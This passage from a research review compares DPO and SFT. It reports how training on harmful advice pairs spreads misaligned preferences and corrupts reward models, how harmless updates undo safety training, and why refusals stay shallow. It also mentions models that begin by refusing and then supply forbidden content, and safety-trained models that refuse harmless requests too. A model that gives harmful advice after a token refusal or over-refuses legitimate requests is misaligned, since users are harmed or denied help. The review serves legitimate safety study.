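| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% |

In Llama, DPO spread the preference for harmful advice further than SFT did. After training on medical pairs, Llama favoured the harmful answer in 70 per cent of legal pairs with DPO and 42 per cent with SFT, up from 15 per cent before training. In Qwen, SFT had the larger effect.

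When the models wrote their own answers to eight open-ended questions about general subjects, however, SFT models gave misaligned answers 1.2 to 8 per cent of the time, while DPO produced none in 800 answers. As with Manacá, DPO had changed how a model ranked fixed answers but had not visibly changed what it wrote.

This does not show that DPO is safe with bad data. The eight questions did not ask for medical or financial advice, so the DPO models might still have given harmful answers to people who did. Nearly all the configurations were also run only once. DPO may have learned less from 1,000 pairs, or its link to the reference model could help explain the result. Puri and Prakash cite earlier work in which a KL penalty helped confine bad behaviour to its original subject.

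The two methods also changed Llama's internal representations in opposite ways. The researchers measured the angle between the model's hidden states at the end of a sound answer and a harmful one. The angle was 19 degrees before training, 51 to 56 degrees after DPO, and 8 to 9 degrees after SFT. DPO made the two kinds of answer easier to tell apart, which fits a loss that depends on their difference. SFT never used the sound answers. The changes in Qwen were in the same direction but much smaller.

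Reward models were even more vulnerable. After training on the same 1,000 pairs, they scored the harmful answer higher in at least 88 per cent of new pairs, but lost only 3 to 5 points on a general benchmark. If an advisory service used such a model to label its preference pairs, it would train its adviser towards harmful answers, and the problem would barely show in the benchmark score.

### Harmless updates that undo safety training

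Advisory services have to update their models when tax rules, treatments or products change. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (*When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, 2026) studied how such updates affect earlier safety training. For SFT, they trained base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones paired with safe replies. For DPO, they started with models that could already follow instructions and trained them on preference pairs for 10,000 safety prompts. They then gave every model further SFT on harmless instructions.

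They also compared two kinds of safety data, standard and natural. The standard data were fixed refusal sentences for SFT and a public dataset's own pairs for DPO. The natural SFT data explained why a particular request was harmful. For the natural DPO data, they sampled 50 of the model's own answers to each prompt and chose one that was both safe and helpful. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after safety training and again after the harmless update.

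| Safety training and model | Standard data | Natural data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| SFT, Mistral 7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| SFT, Llama 3 8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 35.1 → 60.6 |
| DPO, Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.06 → 75.4 | 0.19 → 71.3 |
| DPO, Alpaca 7B | 66.3 → 86.8 | 58.1 → 84.4 |
| DPO, Vicuna 7B | 7.6 → 48.5 | 3.5 → 45.8 |

The DPO version of Mistral almost never gave harmful answers before the update, but gave them about three quarters of the time afterwards. A nearly perfect safety score is therefore weak evidence of how long the behaviour will last. The table cannot show whether SFT or DPO is more durable, because the starting models and the amounts of safety data differed.

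Zhang and colleagues blame formulaic refusals. About half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with the same few words. A model trained to give a fixed refusal learned it within about 100 steps, as quickly as it learned a fixed sentence unrelated to safety. The model may have learned to produce a stock phrase whenever a prompt looked harmful, without learning much about why it should refuse.

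Natural replies also needed smaller changes to the model. For one batch of harmful prompts, the size of the gradient at the output layer was 59 for a fixed refusal and 7 for natural replies. The natural replies differed in both length and content, so this measurement does not show how much each contributed to the gap.

Models trained on natural data gave fewer harmful answers after the update in all six comparisons, but mostly because they started from a lower rate. The increase during the update was smaller with natural data in only three of the six. The evidence that natural data makes a model safer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the safety last.

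### When DPO is the update

DPO usually follows SFT, so it can erase behaviour learned in SFT. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found that the size of this loss can depend on the last text used in pretraining. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics, or discussions of harmful requests and how to correct unsafe replies. They then gave all six the same SFT, which included refusals.

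After SFT, the copies scored within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction-following and general ability. They then went through DPO with 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which reward general helpfulness. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the copy that had ended its pretraining on web pages and by 24.0 points in the copy that had ended on safety text.

The benefit depended on the safety text coming last. In a further test, two copies were trained on the same web and safety text in opposite orders. After DPO, the copy trained on safety text last lost about 21 points on average, and the other lost about 36. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task had the same side effect, with the web copy losing 16.9 points and the safety copy 6.1.

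The protection came mostly from the safety copy refusing more often in general, including when requests were harmless. A separate classifier rated the two copies' answers as similarly harmful. The effect also nearly vanished in a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, where the same 500 million tokens gave only about half a point of protection. Advisory services rarely control pretraining, so lowering the DPO learning rate is more practical. Doing so reduced the loss of refusals in both copies.

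### What DPO leaves in place

DPO may suppress unwanted behaviour without removing the parts of the model that produce it, which is one reason the behaviour can return. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make a small GPT-2 model write less toxic text. The internal components that promoted toxic words remained almost unchanged, and the model had learned to bypass them.

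Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, suggest why safety training can be shallow with both SFT and DPO. Once a language model has begun an answer, it tends to continue in the same direction. If it has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", it can usually finish the refusal without further training.

In SFT, when a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the push on that token's score is 1 − p. The push is therefore 0.98 for the first word of a refusal if the model gives it a probability of 0.02, but only 0.01 for a later word with a probability of 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove that the signal from later tokens is also small at the start of DPO, provided the model is nearly certain of them.

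Real models' predictions are less certain than this. In tests on two Llama models, the probability of the next token in a refusal rose sharply after the first few words, but only to around 0.5, so the proof describes a tendency, and later tokens still contribute something. The proof may fit Manacá poorly, because a small model that almost never refused may also have been poor at predicting how a refusal continues.

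This tendency may help explain why some of the models Choi and colleagues tested began by refusing and then gave the forbidden content. An advice model could likewise learn to open with a warning about concentration risk and then recommend the share anyway.
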